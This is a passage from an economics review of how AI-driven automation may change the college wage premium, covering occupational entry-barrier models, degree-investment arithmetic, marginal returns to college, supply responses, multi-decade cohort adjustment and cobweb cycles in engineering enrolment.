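The estimate of 0.89 is weaker evidence about today's AI than it seems. Luduvice and Pinheiro had no long record of AI investment, so they used investment in computers and related hardware instead, with the conditions specific to AI applying from 2013. Most of that hardware did ordinary computing, so the estimate mainly shows that graduates and computers complemented each other, which was already the standard view of earlier decades. It also can't show whether AI helps or replaces non-graduates, because the version of the model they estimated lets AI work only alongside graduates.

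The result held when the AI period started in 1995, 2000 or 2005, with elasticities between 0.89 and 0.92, so complementarity is a reasonable reading for the years before generative AI spread. This evidence doesn't show whether complementarity still holds when AI can complete a whole task by itself, and the model's two experiments give opposite results depending on which change is larger.

### Can AI let other workers into graduate jobs?

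In all of these models, workers either can do expert work or can't. AI might make that division less sharp. With a good AI assistant, a paralegal could prepare documents that used to require a lawyer. More people would then compete for graduate jobs, even if the number of graduates stayed the same.

*Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) models how AI affects wages when each occupation requires a certain level of expertise and workers can enter only those whose requirement they meet. In the model, AI saves time, which makes workers more productive and raises demand for their work. It also changes the expertise an occupation requires. Where the requirement falls, more people qualify, which puts downward pressure on wages.

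To measure both, they used 19,265 task descriptions covering 923 occupations from O*NET, the US government's database of jobs. They asked a language model to rate how much expertise each task needs from a person working alone and from a person with an AI assistant. With the assistant, the share of tasks in the second-highest of five expertise categories, which typically need about a year of training, fell from 30 to 8 percent. They also removed the tasks that AI could do almost entirely alone, about a fifth of the total. In the average occupation, the share of the workforce that qualifies rose by 11 percentage points.

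Whether automation makes an occupation easier to enter depends on which tasks it removes. University teaching assistants and aerospace engineers have similar shares of tasks that AI can automate. For teaching assistants, these include demanding tasks such as grading, so automating them raises the share of workers who could do the job by nearly 30 percentage points. For aerospace engineers, they are mostly documentation and record-keeping. Automating these leaves the hard part of the job, so the pool of qualified people hardly changes.

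Hosseini and Lichtinger then computed how AI affects wage inequality between occupations. The variance of log wages, a measure of how spread out wages are, starts at 0.201. It falls to 0.187 if AI only lowers entry barriers and rises to 0.253 if AI only raises productivity. With both effects, it rises to 0.230.

Lower barriers reduce wages most in the middle and upper-middle of the pay scale. Low-paid occupations gain because some of their workers leave for better jobs. The best-paid occupations lose little because few people are close to qualifying for them, even with AI's help. Productivity gains are largest in the best-paid occupations. In a related model by Althoff and Reichardt, these gains are roughly equal across the pay scale, so AI's overall effect is more equalising.

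A second version of the model covers only entry barriers and tracks workers as they retrain. AI shortens the average time needed to switch occupations from 1.15 to 0.89 years. In the long run, the number of lawyers and related professionals more than doubles and their wages fall by about 17 percent. Half of the total reduction in inequality occurs within five years and 80 percent within nine.

These results concern occupations, so they are only indirect evidence about the college premium. They suggest that AI could raise pay for the most expert graduates while lowering it for many others, a difference that an average premium would not show. The estimates also use a language model to assess what people could do with AI, and those assessments are hard to check against actual hiring.

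Hosseini and Lichtinger's main results also leave out firms replacing workers with AI, which is central to Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. When Hosseini and Lichtinger added this effect, inequality rose strongly under some plausible assumptions and fell under others, depending on the price of AI services and how easily firms can use them in place of workers. They found no good data on either.

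## How does a person decide whether a degree is worth it?

Economists usually treat a degree as an investment, in which a student gives up money for a few years and earns higher wages afterwards. Gary Becker and Jacob Mincer developed this approach in the 1950s and 1960s, and economists still use it to model how the supply of graduates responds to pay.

### The investment rule

A person should enrol if

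sum over working years of (wH − wL)/(1 + r)^t  >  sum over study years of (tuition + wL)/(1 + r)^t + effort

Here wH and wL are the wages a person expects with and without a degree, and t is the number of years since the start of college. Students can be wrong about both wages. The discount rate, r, measures how much less a person values money that arrives a year later. It is high for people who are impatient or can borrow only at high interest. Effort is the money value of everything unpleasant about studying, minus the value of whatever the student enjoys about it.

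The wages students give up are a large part of the cost. According to CNBC's *College is worth the money for most graduates, new Fed research finds*, a degree cost about $180,000 in 2024, counting both what students paid and the full-time wages they lost. During the pandemic, the New York Fed estimated that the return to college had risen, largely because high unemployment reduced the wages students gave up.

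Suppose a student spreads that $180,000 over four years, at $5,000 a year in tuition and $40,000 a year in lost wages. After graduating, she earns $68,000 a year for 40 years, compared with $40,000 without the degree, a wage ratio of 1.70. The table shows the net value of her degree at that ratio, and its value if graduate pay dropped to $61,200, which would lower the ratio by 10 percent to 1.53. The calculation leaves out effort, taxes and wage growth, and assumes that she is certain to graduate.

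| Discount rate | Net value if the ratio is 1.70 | Net value if the ratio is 1.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $420,000 | $276,000 |
| 6% | $188,000 | $103,000 |
| 10% | $49,000 | −$1,000 |

The yearly gain is only the part of graduate pay above $40,000, so a 10 percent fall in graduate pay cuts it by 24 percent, from $28,000 to $21,200. At a discount rate of 3 percent, she should still enrol unless she strongly dislikes studying. If she would pay $300,000 to avoid four years of it, she should enrol at the old level of graduate pay but not at the new one. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the fall makes the degree a slight loss even if she does not mind studying at all.

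The rate of return is the discount rate at which the net value is zero. In the example it is 12.8 percent before the fall and 9.9 percent after. The first figure is close to the 12.5 percent that Abel and Deitz (2025) estimated for the typical American graduate in *Is College Still Worth It?* Their companion post, *When College Might Not Be Worth It*, found that a degree had not paid off for at least a quarter of graduates. CBS News gives that group's rate of return as 2.6 percent.

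### The gain arrives late

The example assumes the gain is the same every year, but in practice it starts small. Deming found in *Why Do Wages Grow Faster for Educated Workers?* that the college premium rises from 27 percent at age 25 to 60 percent at age 55. The main reason is that graduates soon move into professional jobs, where pay grows more with experience.

In *Educational Attainment and the Evolution of Cumulative Earnings across 45 US Birth Cohorts* (2026), Wu and Liu used tax records for 1.4 million Americans to add up earnings over 20-year periods. Among men born in 1953–1957, the typical college graduate earned $354,000 more than the typical high-school graduate between the ages of 25 and 44, and $570,000 more between 45 and 64. About 60 percent of the men's gain came after age 45. For women, the figures were $229,000 and $320,000.

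Wages at a single age also miss the effect of time out of work. For women born in 1973–1977, the premium was 0.36 log points at age 25 and 0.57 at age 45, but the premium in total earnings over those 20 years was 0.61, partly because graduates spent 1.4 more years in full-time work.

A gain is worth less the later it comes, especially to someone with a high discount rate. Suppose the gain in the example starts at $14,000 a year and rises steadily to $42,000, so that the 40-year total is unchanged. The degree's net value then falls from $420,000 to $362,000 at a discount rate of 3 percent, and from $49,000 to a loss of $6,000 at 10 percent.

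Entry wages are therefore a poor guide to whether a degree pays. At a 3 percent discount rate, the student would value the degree at $124,000, about a third of its true value, if she assumed that the starting gain of $14,000 would never grow.

Entry wages are a better guide to how one generation will compare with the next. Wu and Liu found that the premium rose with age in much the same way for every generation, and that it grew over time mainly because each new generation started work with a larger one. If that pattern holds, a lower premium among new graduates would last for their whole careers. But the youngest workers in the study were born in 1977, so it can't show whether AI will change how the premium grows with age.

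### Why people choose differently

If everyone faced the figures in the example, people with the same discount rate and the same dislike of studying would make the same choice. In reality, people also differ in how much a degree raises their pay, how they can fund it and how likely they are to finish.

The standard way to model differences in pay comes from A. D. Roy's 1951 model of occupational choice, in which each person compares the wages they could earn on two paths. Someone who would make an excellent electrician and an average lawyer gains little from a law degree, while someone with no talent for manual work may gain a lot. People sort themselves by comparative advantage, choosing what they are relatively best at.

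Willis and Rosen, in *Education and Self-Selection* (1979), found that men with larger expected lifetime gains from college were more likely to go. Their sample was American men who had taken air-force aptitude tests during the Second World War. Those who went to college would have earned less as high-school graduates than similar men who stopped at high school, and those who stopped would have earned less with college than similar men who went. The wage gap between the two groups therefore understates what the college men gained and overstates what the others would have gained.

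Money affects the choice too, even when students can borrow the whole cost of college. In the model in *Risk, the College Premium, and Aggregate Human Capital Investment* (Athreya and Eberly, 2018), they can do so, but poorer students are still less likely to enrol. A student who borrows and then fails to graduate has to repay the loan without a graduate's wage, which is easier for someone with savings. *The Return to College* (Hendricks and Leukhina, 2014) puts the share of college students who never earn a bachelor's degree at nearly half.

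### The marginal student gains less than the average graduate

A small change in the wage premium changes the decisions only of marginal students, who were close to indifferent about getting a degree. The average premium mostly reflects people who were never in doubt about whether to get one.

In *Estimating Marginal Returns to Education*, Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil (2010) estimated how the wage gain from college differed between people who were more and less eager to go, among white American men who reached college age around 1980. They used circumstances that make college easier or harder to attend, such as local tuition and whether the county had a college, and assumed that these don't affect later wages directly. They then estimated the gain at different levels of eagerness from how wages changed as these circumstances raised the chance of attending.

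Men who attended college gained 14.3 percent in wages per year of study. A man picked at random would have gained 6.7 percent, and the men who did not attend would have lost 0.7 percent. For marginal students, the estimates range from 1.5 to 8.7 percent, depending on the method and on which policy draws them in. All of these figures are imprecise, and the estimate for non-attenders has a standard error of 7 percentage points. Still, the researchers could reject equal gains for everyone and found the largest gains among the men most eager to attend.

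In *The Option Value of Human Capital*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2017) model students who learn at college how much a degree would raise their pay and can quit if it isn't worth it. In the model, if students who were nearly indifferent about enrolling did enroll, 95 percent would quit before earning a four-year degree, and the group's average wage gain would be 16 percent, compared with a college premium of 93 percent in the data.

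*Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (Mountjoy, 2025) compared applicants to Texas public universities who scored just above an admission cutoff with those just below it. The students who got in because of the cutoff earned less at first, overtook the others around six years after applying, and earned about 8 percent more from the eighth year on. Their rate of return was 26 percent, because grants covered nearly all of the extra tuition. At a discount rate of 3 percent, their lifetime gain was worth about $70,000. Students from low-income families gained less, and they completed fewer degrees and chose lower-paying subjects.

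A low return for marginal students in the Roy model is consistent with a high return for people whom universities turn away. The model's marginal students could go to university and are unsure whether to. The students Mountjoy studied wanted a place, and a test score decided whether they got one, so there is no reason to think they were nearly indifferent about going. If rejected, most would have gone to another college, and only 6 percent would have skipped higher education.

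### Enrolment changes the measured premium

If marginal students earn less than other graduates, the measured premium changes when they enrol or stay away, even if employers pay the same for any given skill. Suppose 40 of every 100 people take degrees and earn $68,000 on average, while everyone else earns $40,000. If four marginal students who would have earned $56,000 as graduates skip university and earn $40,000 instead, the remaining 36 graduates average about $69,300, and the premium rises from 70 to 73 percent. If automation makes degrees less attractive, this effect will hide part of the fall in what employers pay for graduates' skills.

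Carneiro and Lee (2010), in *Trends in Quality-Adjusted Skill Premia in the United States, 1960–2000*, compared people who worked in the same region but were born in different ones. They found a lower graduate wage premium among those from places and generations where more people went to college. They concluded that rising enrolment had lowered the average quality of graduates and so reduced the premium by 6 percentage points, though it still rose by 20 points between 1960 and 2000. Quality may have fallen because the additional students were weaker or because colleges had fewer resources per student.

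*The Expansion of College Education in the United States*, a study of the 1940–1990 censuses, found that men from highly educated generations earned a slightly smaller premium, but that this explained little of the recent changes in the premium. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### From individual choices to a supply curve

A person enrols if the discounted wage gain from a degree, B, exceeds its total cost, including lost wages. As in the model by Fonseca and colleagues, the supply of graduates is the sum of these choices across people with different costs. We assume for now that B is the same for everyone and that everyone who enrols finishes. The share of a generation that takes a degree, S, is then the share whose cost is below B. When the premium falls, B falls, and people whose costs lie between the old and new B no longer enrol.

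The supply response, η, is the percentage change in relative supply after a 1 percent change in the wage ratio, once every generation at work has chosen under the new premium. Relative supply is then S/(1 − S). If a 1 percent change in the ratio moves m percent of a generation across the threshold, then

η = m / [S(1 − S)]

because a small change in the log of S/(1 − S) equals the change in S divided by S(1 − S).

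In the worked example with a 3 percent discount rate, a 1 percent fall in the ratio lowers B by about $14,400. If S is 40 percent and 0.5 percent of people have costs between the old and new values of B, η is 0.5/0.24, or 2.1. If only 0.1 percent do, η is 0.4. The supply response is therefore larger when more people are close to indifferent about getting a degree.

American supply grew so slowly after the premium rose that η seems to be below 1, unless rising costs and poorer colleges masked the response. With S at 40 percent, η is 1 if 0.24 percent of people are in the band. If costs were spread evenly, they would have to range over about $6 million for η to be as low as 1, or about $2 million if everyone discounted at 10 percent. Tuition and effort surely don't vary that much, so something else must be limiting the response.

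The average gain from a degree may have risen less than the wage premium. In the model by Lee and colleagues, the observed premium rose by 57 percentage points between 1980 and 2005, but the average person's return to a degree rose by 12 points. Most of the remaining rise came from a wider spread of returns, because students who learned that they would gain little dropped out and were not counted as graduates.

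Dropout risk also limits the response. Athreya and Eberly point out that someone unlikely to finish has little reason to care about the premium. For a student with a one-in-five chance of graduating, a 1 percent rise in the ratio raises the expected gain by $2,900, compared with $14,400 for a student certain to graduate. In the early 1990s, 44 percent of high-school graduates in the lowest quarter of maths scores enrolled in college, twice the share of the 1970s. But the share of these enrollees who finished a bachelor's degree fell from 26 to 11 percent, so the share of the whole group with a degree stayed at 5 or 6 percent.

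Limited access has a similar effect. If universities have no more places, a higher premium attracts more applicants but doesn't produce more graduates. Ability can also be a hard limit, as in the growth model of Klaus Prettner and Holger Strulik, where only people above an ability threshold get degrees.

Athreya and Eberly show how dropout risk bends the supply curve with a simple model. Each person has a chance p of finishing, and the cost of college, c, is the same for everyone. A person enrols if p·B is larger than c. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then

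share enrolling = 1 − c/B

share graduating = ½·[1 − (c/B)²]

About 70 percent of young Americans enrol, which corresponds to a c/B of 0.3 and a graduating share of 45.5 percent. As in the worked example, a 10 percent fall in the wage ratio lowers B by 24 percent. Enrolment then drops to 60 percent and the graduating share to 42 percent, so η is about 1.3. A 10 percent rise in the ratio has a smaller effect, raising enrolment to 76 percent and the graduating share to 47 percent, so η is about 0.7.

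The exact figures depend on p being evenly spread, but the asymmetry has a more general cause. A rising premium can draw in only people with poor chances of finishing, because those with better chances have already enrolled. A falling premium discourages people with somewhat better chances, so it reduces the number of graduates by more than an equal rise would increase it. Evidence from the decades when the premium rose may therefore understate how much enrolment would respond to a large fall. Athreya and Eberly expect students who are likely to finish to keep enrolling if the premium changes only slightly in either direction.

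## What happens to the premium once enrolment responds?

If fewer young people take degrees after automation lowers the premium, graduates become scarcer and the premium partly recovers. The size of the recovery depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, and the supply response, η, while its speed depends mainly on how quickly new generations replace older ones in the workforce.

### How much of the fall lasts?

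Let d be the change in the log premium that automation would cause if the number of graduates stayed the same. Let p be the change that actually happens and x the change in the log of relative supply, both compared with a world without the automation. The demand curve from the race model then becomes

p = d − x/σ

Once every generation at work has chosen under the new premium, the supply curve is

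x = η·p

Putting the second equation into the first gives p = d − (η/σ)·p, and solving for p gives

p = d · σ/(σ + η)

The fraction σ/(σ + η) is the share of the initial fall that lasts. Suppose σ is 1.6 and automation would lower the premium by 10 log points if the number of graduates stayed fixed, so d is −0.10. If η is 1, the long-run fall is 0.10 × 1.6/2.6, or 6.2 log points. If η is 3, it is 0.10 × 1.6/4.6, or 3.5 log points.

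The premium doesn't recover fully for any finite η. Enrolment falls only because the premium is lower. If the premium returned to its old level, enrolment would too, and graduates would no longer be scarce enough to keep the premium there. The fall in enrolment is modest. If 40 percent of each generation used to take degrees, the share settles at about 38.5 percent when η is 1 and 37.5 percent when η is 3.

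When σ is higher, the premium falls less, but a larger share of the fall lasts. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model, automation that takes a share *a* of graduates' tasks lowers the premium by *a*/σ when supply is fixed, so the long-run fall is *a*/(σ + η). Suppose *a* is 16 percent and η is 1. If σ is 1.6, the premium falls by 10 log points at first and by 6.2 in the long run. If σ is 4, it falls by 4 at first and by 3.2 in the long run. In the second case 80 percent of the fall lasts, because having fewer graduates does little to raise their pay when employers can easily hire other workers instead.

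### Why the recovery takes decades

Each new generation makes up only about one fortieth of the workforce, so a single line describes how relative supply changes from one year to the next:

x(next year) = x + (1/40)·(η·p − x), where p = d − x/σ

Each new generation supplies η·p and replaces workers who supply x on average. The equation is an approximation for small changes. It assumes that students base their decisions on current wages, and it ignores the four years they spend studying.

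The table shows the change in the premium, in log points, after automation takes 16 percent of graduates' tasks all at once.

| Years since automation | σ = 1.6, η = 1 | σ = 1.6, η = 3 | σ = 4, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.0 | −10.0 | −4.0 |
| 10 | −8.7 | −6.6 | −3.8 |
| 20 | −7.8 | −4.9 | −3.6 |
| 40 | −6.9 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Long run | −6.2 | −3.5 | −3.2 |
| Time to half of the recovery | 17 years | 9 years | 22 years |

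For the first few years, the premium falls by nearly the full amount whatever the values of σ and η. If σ is low, the true outcome probably lies between those in the first two columns. Of the two, η = 1 is more likely, because the supply of American graduates responded so weakly when the premium rose after 1980.

The premium recovers faster when η is high because the first generations cut enrolment by more than the long-run amount. When η is 3, the share of a generation taking degrees drops from 40 to 33 percent right after the automation, then rises to 37.5 percent as the premium recovers. Enrolment would begin to rise again even though demand for graduates had not recovered.

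The equation treats the people who retire each year as average workers, but they are the oldest, and for forty years all of them will have chosen their education before the automation. Allowing for this speeds up the recovery. With σ at 1.6 and η at 1, the premium would be down 7.3 log points after 20 years instead of 7.8, and it would rise somewhat past its final level before settling. The equation also assumes that students go by current wages, and the recovery is slower if they look ahead. Someone who starts work just after the automation faces an average fall of about 8 log points over a 40-year career, not 10, so fewer people would stay away. Going by current wages can also set off cycles in enrolment.

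### A recovering premium is not recovering demand

In the simulation, relative demand for graduates drops by 16 log points and stays there. The premium rises again only because there are fewer graduates, so an economist who looked only at wages might wrongly conclude that demand had recovered. Including supply corrects the mistake, because the race model infers the change in demand as σ·p + x, where p is the change in the premium and x is the change in relative supply. With σ at 1.6 and η at 1, both p and x end up at −6.15 log points, and 1.6 × (−6.15) − 6.15 gives the original −16. The measured premium still overstates the recovery if the people who skip university would have earned less than other graduates.

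Part of the recovery in the premium comes from lower pay for non-graduates, because people who skip university join the non-graduate workforce and push down wages there. If graduates and non-graduates earn equal shares of all wages, half of the 3.8-point recovery comes from higher graduate wages and half from lower non-graduate wages. High-skill automation should raise non-graduates' pay in the long run, as firms build more machines, but falling enrolment offsets some of that gain.

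### A model with schooling and training

Heckman, Lochner and Taber (1998), in *Explaining Rising Wage Inequality*, simulated a similar transition in much more detail. As in the model by Fonseca and colleagues, people compare lifetime earnings with and without college, then divide their working time between producing and training. They also differ in ability. Firms combine the two kinds of skill with an estimated σ of 1.44. The researchers fitted the earnings side of the model to a survey that followed young white American men from 1979.

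They then made technology favour graduates by 3.6 percent more each year for 30 years, starting in the mid-1970s. Nobody expects the shift, but once it begins, people foresee the whole path of wages. The shift raises demand for graduates, the opposite of high-skill automation, so applying the result to AI requires reversing the argument.

The price of a unit of graduate skill rises straight away. The wage gap between graduates and others lags behind at first, because graduates spend more time training and less time earning. High-school workers see the price of their skill falling, so they train less and spend more time earning while it still pays. Later, the wage gap overstates the gap in skill prices. The wage return to a year of schooling rises by 20 to 35 percent within 10 to 15 years. Once technology stops shifting, the gap in skill prices narrows as new graduates continue to enter the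 workforce.

If demand for graduates fell gradually instead, the same reasoning implies that graduates would train less and produce more while their skills still paid well. Their wages would hold up for a while, so the premium would at first understate the damage. If demand fell all at once, as in the cohort simulation, graduates would have no warning and their wages would fall immediately.

The gap between current wages and lifetime returns is also large in this model. Fifteen years into the transition, comparing people of all ages in that year gives a return to schooling of around 15 percent. The generation that starts work that year will earn a return of only 11.5 percent over its career, because the growing supply of graduates erodes the premium. During a fall in the premium, current wages would instead make a degree look worse than it turns out to be.

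To test the model, Heckman and colleagues started the technology shift in 1960 and added the baby boom by making the generations that entered between 1965 and 1980 about a third larger. The simulated premium rises by 6.7 log points in the 1960s, falls by 5.3 in the 1970s and rises by 11.7 in the 1980s, matching the pattern in actual wages. The model fits enrolment less well, because simulated enrolment jumps as soon as the technology arrives. They attributed this to the assumption of perfect foresight and thought that a version in which news of the change spreads slowly would fit better.

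The change in the premium depends heavily on how widely people's personal costs of college vary. In an earlier version of the simulation, the premium rises by 3.8 log points over 20 years. Narrowing the spread of costs by one standard deviation of its estimate cuts the rise to 1.2, and widening it by the same amount increases the rise to 5.9. With a narrow spread, many people are close to indifferent between going to college and not going, so a small change in pay brings in many new graduates. η plays the same role in the simpler formula. The fivefold range is a reason not to rely on any single simulation of the transition.

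### What tuition subsidies show about the supply response

Heckman and colleagues asked whether governments could narrow the college wage premium by sending more people to college. They calculated that reversing the premium's rise between 1979 and 1987 would have required turning about 5.4 million high-school workers into college workers, in a workforce of 120 million. At the time, the economy was gaining about 1.8 million college-level workers a year.

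A subsidy meets the same feedback as automation. Suppose it would raise relative supply by u if wages didn't change. The extra graduates lower the premium by x/σ, which discourages others, so x = u − (η/σ)·x. Solving for x gives

x = u · σ/(σ + η)

The share of the extra enrolment that survives is thus the same fraction as the share of a fall in the premium that lasts.

*General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects*, by Heckman, Lochner and Taber, simulates a $500 increase in the tuition subsidy, paid for by a proportional tax. With wages held fixed, college attendance rises by 5.3 percent. Once wages adjust, it rises by only 0.46 percent. The short-run effect is also very small if students foresee how the extra graduates will affect wages. If they assume that current wages will last, the short-run effect is close to the fixed-wage figure.

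If wages stayed fixed, a much larger subsidy of $5,000 would bring about an additional 24 percent of the population into college. When wages adjust, it brings in 2.5 percent, while 0.3 percent who would have gone stay away. People who go to college with or without the subsidy lose about $7,700 in lifetime earnings, in 1995 dollars, because more graduates compete for the same work, but the subsidy leaves them $420 ahead. People who never go gain about $9,500 because their labour becomes scarcer, but the taxes that pay for the subsidy absorb all of that gain. A fall in enrolment should have the reverse effect on wages, helping people who take degrees anyway and hurting people who never would have.

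The feedback applies to taxes as well as tuition. *Human Capital Formation and General Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (Heckman, Lochner and Taber, 1999) simulates replacing the progressive income tax on wages with a flat tax that raises the same revenue, which lets graduates keep more of their higher pay. Attendance rises by 18.8 percent if wages and interest rates stay the same, but by only 0.26 percent if they adjust.

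Donghoon Lee reached a very different answer in *An estimable dynamic general equilibrium model of work, schooling and occupational choice*. Lee's model also lets people choose schooling and occupations while wages adjust, and it is fitted to American data for 1968–1993. In the model, a 1 percent rise in tuition lowers enrolment by 1.27 percent when wages are fixed and by 1.05 percent when they respond, so 83 percent of the effect remains.

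Under the formula, the two results imply very different values of η. For only 9 percent of a subsidy's effect to remain, as with the $500 subsidy, η has to be more than ten times σ, or about 15 when σ is 1.44. For 83 percent to remain, η has to be about a fifth of σ, or 0.3. These values are rough, because part of the shrinkage in the first model may come from the tax that pays for the subsidy. If automation initially lowered the premium by 10 log points, less than 1 point would last in the first case and more than 8 in the second.

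The slow growth in the supply of American graduates after 1980 supports the smaller response. Rising costs and poorer colleges could have hidden an η of 1, but hardly one of 15. The strong feedback in the work by Heckman and colleagues arises when many people are nearly indifferent about going to college, and it probably overstates how fully enrolment would restore the premium after high-skill automation.

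### What happens to people who already have degrees?

The supply of graduates rises more easily than it falls. When the premium rises, people already at work can go back to college. *Better Late Than Never* (Yang, 2025) models students who start late or leave for a while to work, as many do. In the model, removing the freedom to enrol at any age would cut the total value of college to people by a quarter, and late access matters most to those who were less advantaged at 18. When the premium falls, graduates keep their degrees, so their number shrinks only as older ones retire and fewer young people replace them. Even if a whole generation didn't go to university, the graduate share of the workforce would drop by only about 1 percentage point in a year, from 40 to 39 percent.

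In Athreya and Eberly's dropout model, a falling premium may discourage more people from enrolling than an equal rise attracts. The response to a fall would then be larger in the end, but it has to come entirely through new generations, which works against this asymmetry.

Older graduates therefore bear a loss they could not have avoided. In the 1998 simulation by Heckman and colleagues, people who had finished college before demand rose received a large windfall when the price of their skill unexpectedly went up. An unexpected fall would impose a matching loss, and at a bad time, since Wu and Liu found that men get about 60 percent of their gain from a degree after age 45. Young people who were nearly indifferent about university can skip it and lose little. Those who would go anyway still earn the lower premium, though the fall is smaller for each later generation. With σ at 1.6 and η at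 1, the average fall over a career is 8.1 log points for people who start work just after the automation, 7.0 for those who start 20 years later and 6.5 for those who start 40 years later.

Graduates can take other jobs, as in the ripple effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. Suppose 40 of every 100 workers are graduates earning $68,000, and the rest earn $40,000. After automation, four of the graduates move into non-graduate work. Pay in graduate jobs falls to $64,000, and the extra competition lowers pay in other jobs to $39,000. The pay gap between the two kinds of job shrinks from 70 to 64 percent. The graduate premium, which compares people with and without degrees, falls further, to 58 percent, because four graduates now earn $39,000. Non-graduates are also worse off, although automation took none of their tasks.

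The formula for the long-run fall already allows for this movement between jobs, because it is part of σ.

### Fast and slow transitions

How easily experienced workers can move seems to vary by technology. In *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024) compared the spread of computers and communications technology after 1980 with the spread of electricity and assembly lines in manufacturing after 1900. For each period, they measured how much each occupation relied on industries that used the new technology, then followed men's employment and wages for forty years.

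In the occupations most exposed to computers, relative wages rose within a decade after 1980, but relative employment grew only after 2000, almost entirely among workers under 30. In the manufacturing period, employment in the exposed occupations grew quickly, workers over 30 moved nearly as much as younger ones, and the manufacturing wage premium changed little. These differences fit the fact that factory work in 1900 involved tasks similar to those in the rest of the economy, while the occupations that grew with computers involved tasks that most other workers had never done.

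Adão and colleagues built these differences into a model in which workers choose their skills when they start work and can later move only as far as those skills allow. If older workers can't switch, the new technology raises relative wages more and for longer. This gives young people a stronger reason to train for it, and the economy then adjusts only as fast as generations replace each other. If older workers switch easily, relative wages barely move and most of the adjustment happens at once. The model reproduces both periods when only the ease of switching changes between them.

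The paper's finding is that people already at work when computers arrived could expect to miss half of the adjustment, but this figure is the missed part divided by the size of the technology shock. As a share of the eventual change in employment, the missed part is about 29 percent with the paper's parameters. The model also assumes that new workers respond very strongly to wages. A permanent 1 percent rise in relative wages eventually raises relative supply by about 20 percent, because the model adds up the discounted gains over a lifetime and applies an elasticity of 0.4 to the sum. The 0.4 is based on an experiment in which a 1 percent rise in expected earnings raised the odds of choosing a college subject by only about 0.4 percent. With a response that weak, the wage effects of computers would have faded much more slowly than in the model. The qualitative result doesn't depend on this,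 since the slow movement of older workers appears directly in the employment data.

In a model where some older workers can retrain after the technology arrives, the transition is faster and generations fare more alike. Easier switching also reduces the welfare lost to slow adjustment, by about a third if a 1 percent rise in relative wages moves 3 percent more of existing workers' labour into the better-paid work, instead of none.

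The 2024 paper leaves open whether AI will resemble computers or factories. In a later column, Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2025) warn that a slow transition could widen inequality between generations and delay productivity gains. Hosseini and Lichtinger's simulation suggests a faster one, since AI in their model shortens the time workers need to change occupations. A quick transition would reduce the drop in the premium for graduates whose tasks AI takes over, but increase competition for everyone else's jobs. If the transition is slow, the drop would stay close to its full size until enough of those graduates had retired.

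## What happens if students misjudge future wages?

Students choose a degree about four years before they earn anything from it, and it then shapes their pay for about forty years, so they have to guess what future wages will be. If many students make the same wrong guess, too many or too few graduate at the same time, which pushes wages away from the level they expected.

### The cobweb model

The simplest theory of how students misjudge future wages is the cobweb model, which assumes they expect today's wages to last. It is named for the pattern that the resulting swings in wages and enrolment trace on a supply-and-demand diagram. The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) illustrates it with the founding of NASA in 1958. Demand for engineers jumps, but training new ones takes about four years, so wages rise sharply and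 employers complain of a shortage. The high wages draw many students into engineering. When they graduate, wages drop and people talk of a glut. Enrolment then falls, which leads to the next shortage.

The same cycle can start with a fall in demand. Suppose a new tool takes over some of the work of newly qualified engineers. Let p be the change in the log of their pay, x the change in the log of their number, and d the change in pay if their number stayed the same. For a single profession, σ is the percentage by which employers cut hiring when pay rises by 1 percent, and η is the percentage by which the number of students rises. Then

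p(t) = d − x(t)/σ

x(t + 4) = η·p(t)

Putting the supply equation into the demand equation gives

p(t + 4) = d − (η/σ)·p(t)

Every four years, the gap between pay and its long-run level changes sign and becomes η/σ times as large as before. The swings die out if η is smaller than σ, that is, if students respond less to pay than employers do. If η and σ are equal, the swings repeat forever, and if η is larger, they grow.

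The table shows the change in pay, in log points, when d is −10 and σ is 2. New engineers compete only with each other in the first two columns of results. In the last column, they join a workforce with forty-year careers.

| Years since the fall in demand | New engineers only, η = 1 | New engineers only, η = 3 | Whole workforce, η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.0 | −10.0 | −10.0 |
| 4 | −5.0 | +5.0 | −9.6 |
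| 8 | −7.5 | −17.5 | −8.2 |
| 12 | −6.3 | +16.3 | −7.1 |
| 16 | −6.9 | −34.4 | −6.3 |
| Long run | −6.7 | never settles | −4.0 |

With η at 1, students who enrol just after the fall expect to earn 10 log points less than engineers used to. Because this puts some students off, those who do enrol end up earning only 5 log points less. The next class expects a loss of 5, so more students enrol and the loss grows to 7.5. If students understood the whole process, pay would settle at its long-run level, 6.7 log points below the old one, as soon as the first of them graduated.

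### Why existing workers dampen the swings

Most professions have far more experienced workers than new ones. Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers, and 25 retire and 25 graduate each year. If one graduating class doubles, the workforce grows by only 2.5 percent and, if σ is 2, pay falls by about 1.2 percent. If the new engineers competed only with each other, doubling their number would cut their pay by almost 30 percent.

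The cohort equation for the premium can show how much this matters once it includes the time spent studying. People who start work next year enrolled three years ago, so

x(next year) = x + (1/40)·(η·p(three years ago) − x)

Pay now moves to its new level without overshooting if η is less than about 3.8 times σ. The swings grow only if η is more than about 18 times σ. For the American college premium, η seems to be about 1 or less, which would rule out cobweb cycles. Even the η of about 15 implied by Heckman and colleagues' tuition simulation would produce only swings that fade.

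Single professions are more exposed to these swings than the graduate labour market as a whole. Students can switch subjects more easily than they can decide for or against university, so η is probably higher. People also leave many occupations long before retirement. If a tenth of the workforce left every year, swings would grow once η passed about 5 times σ. Kuehn and Salzman say engineering has cycles that most labour markets don't, because its courses are long and rigid and firms struggle to find substitutes for engineers.

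### Did engineers and lawyers follow a cobweb?

The labour economist Richard Freeman argued in the 1970s that students did misjudge future wages. Freeman (1976), in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, used American data for 1948–1972. In the model, more first-year students choose engineering when its starting salaries are high, and fewer do when other professions pay well. Starting salaries fall after a large class graduates, which shrinks the next intake. They rise with spending on research and development and with output of durable goods.

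Syverson (1988), in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*, reports that the equations in an earlier version, for 1948–1967, each explained about 90 percent of the variation. Syverson extended the analysis to 1986 and found that relative salaries and research spending still tracked enrolment, while the size of the college-age population did not. The number of first-year engineering students fell to about 30,000 around 1950, reached 80,000 later in the decade, slumped in the early 1970s while the number of 18-year-old men was still growing, and peaked in 1982.

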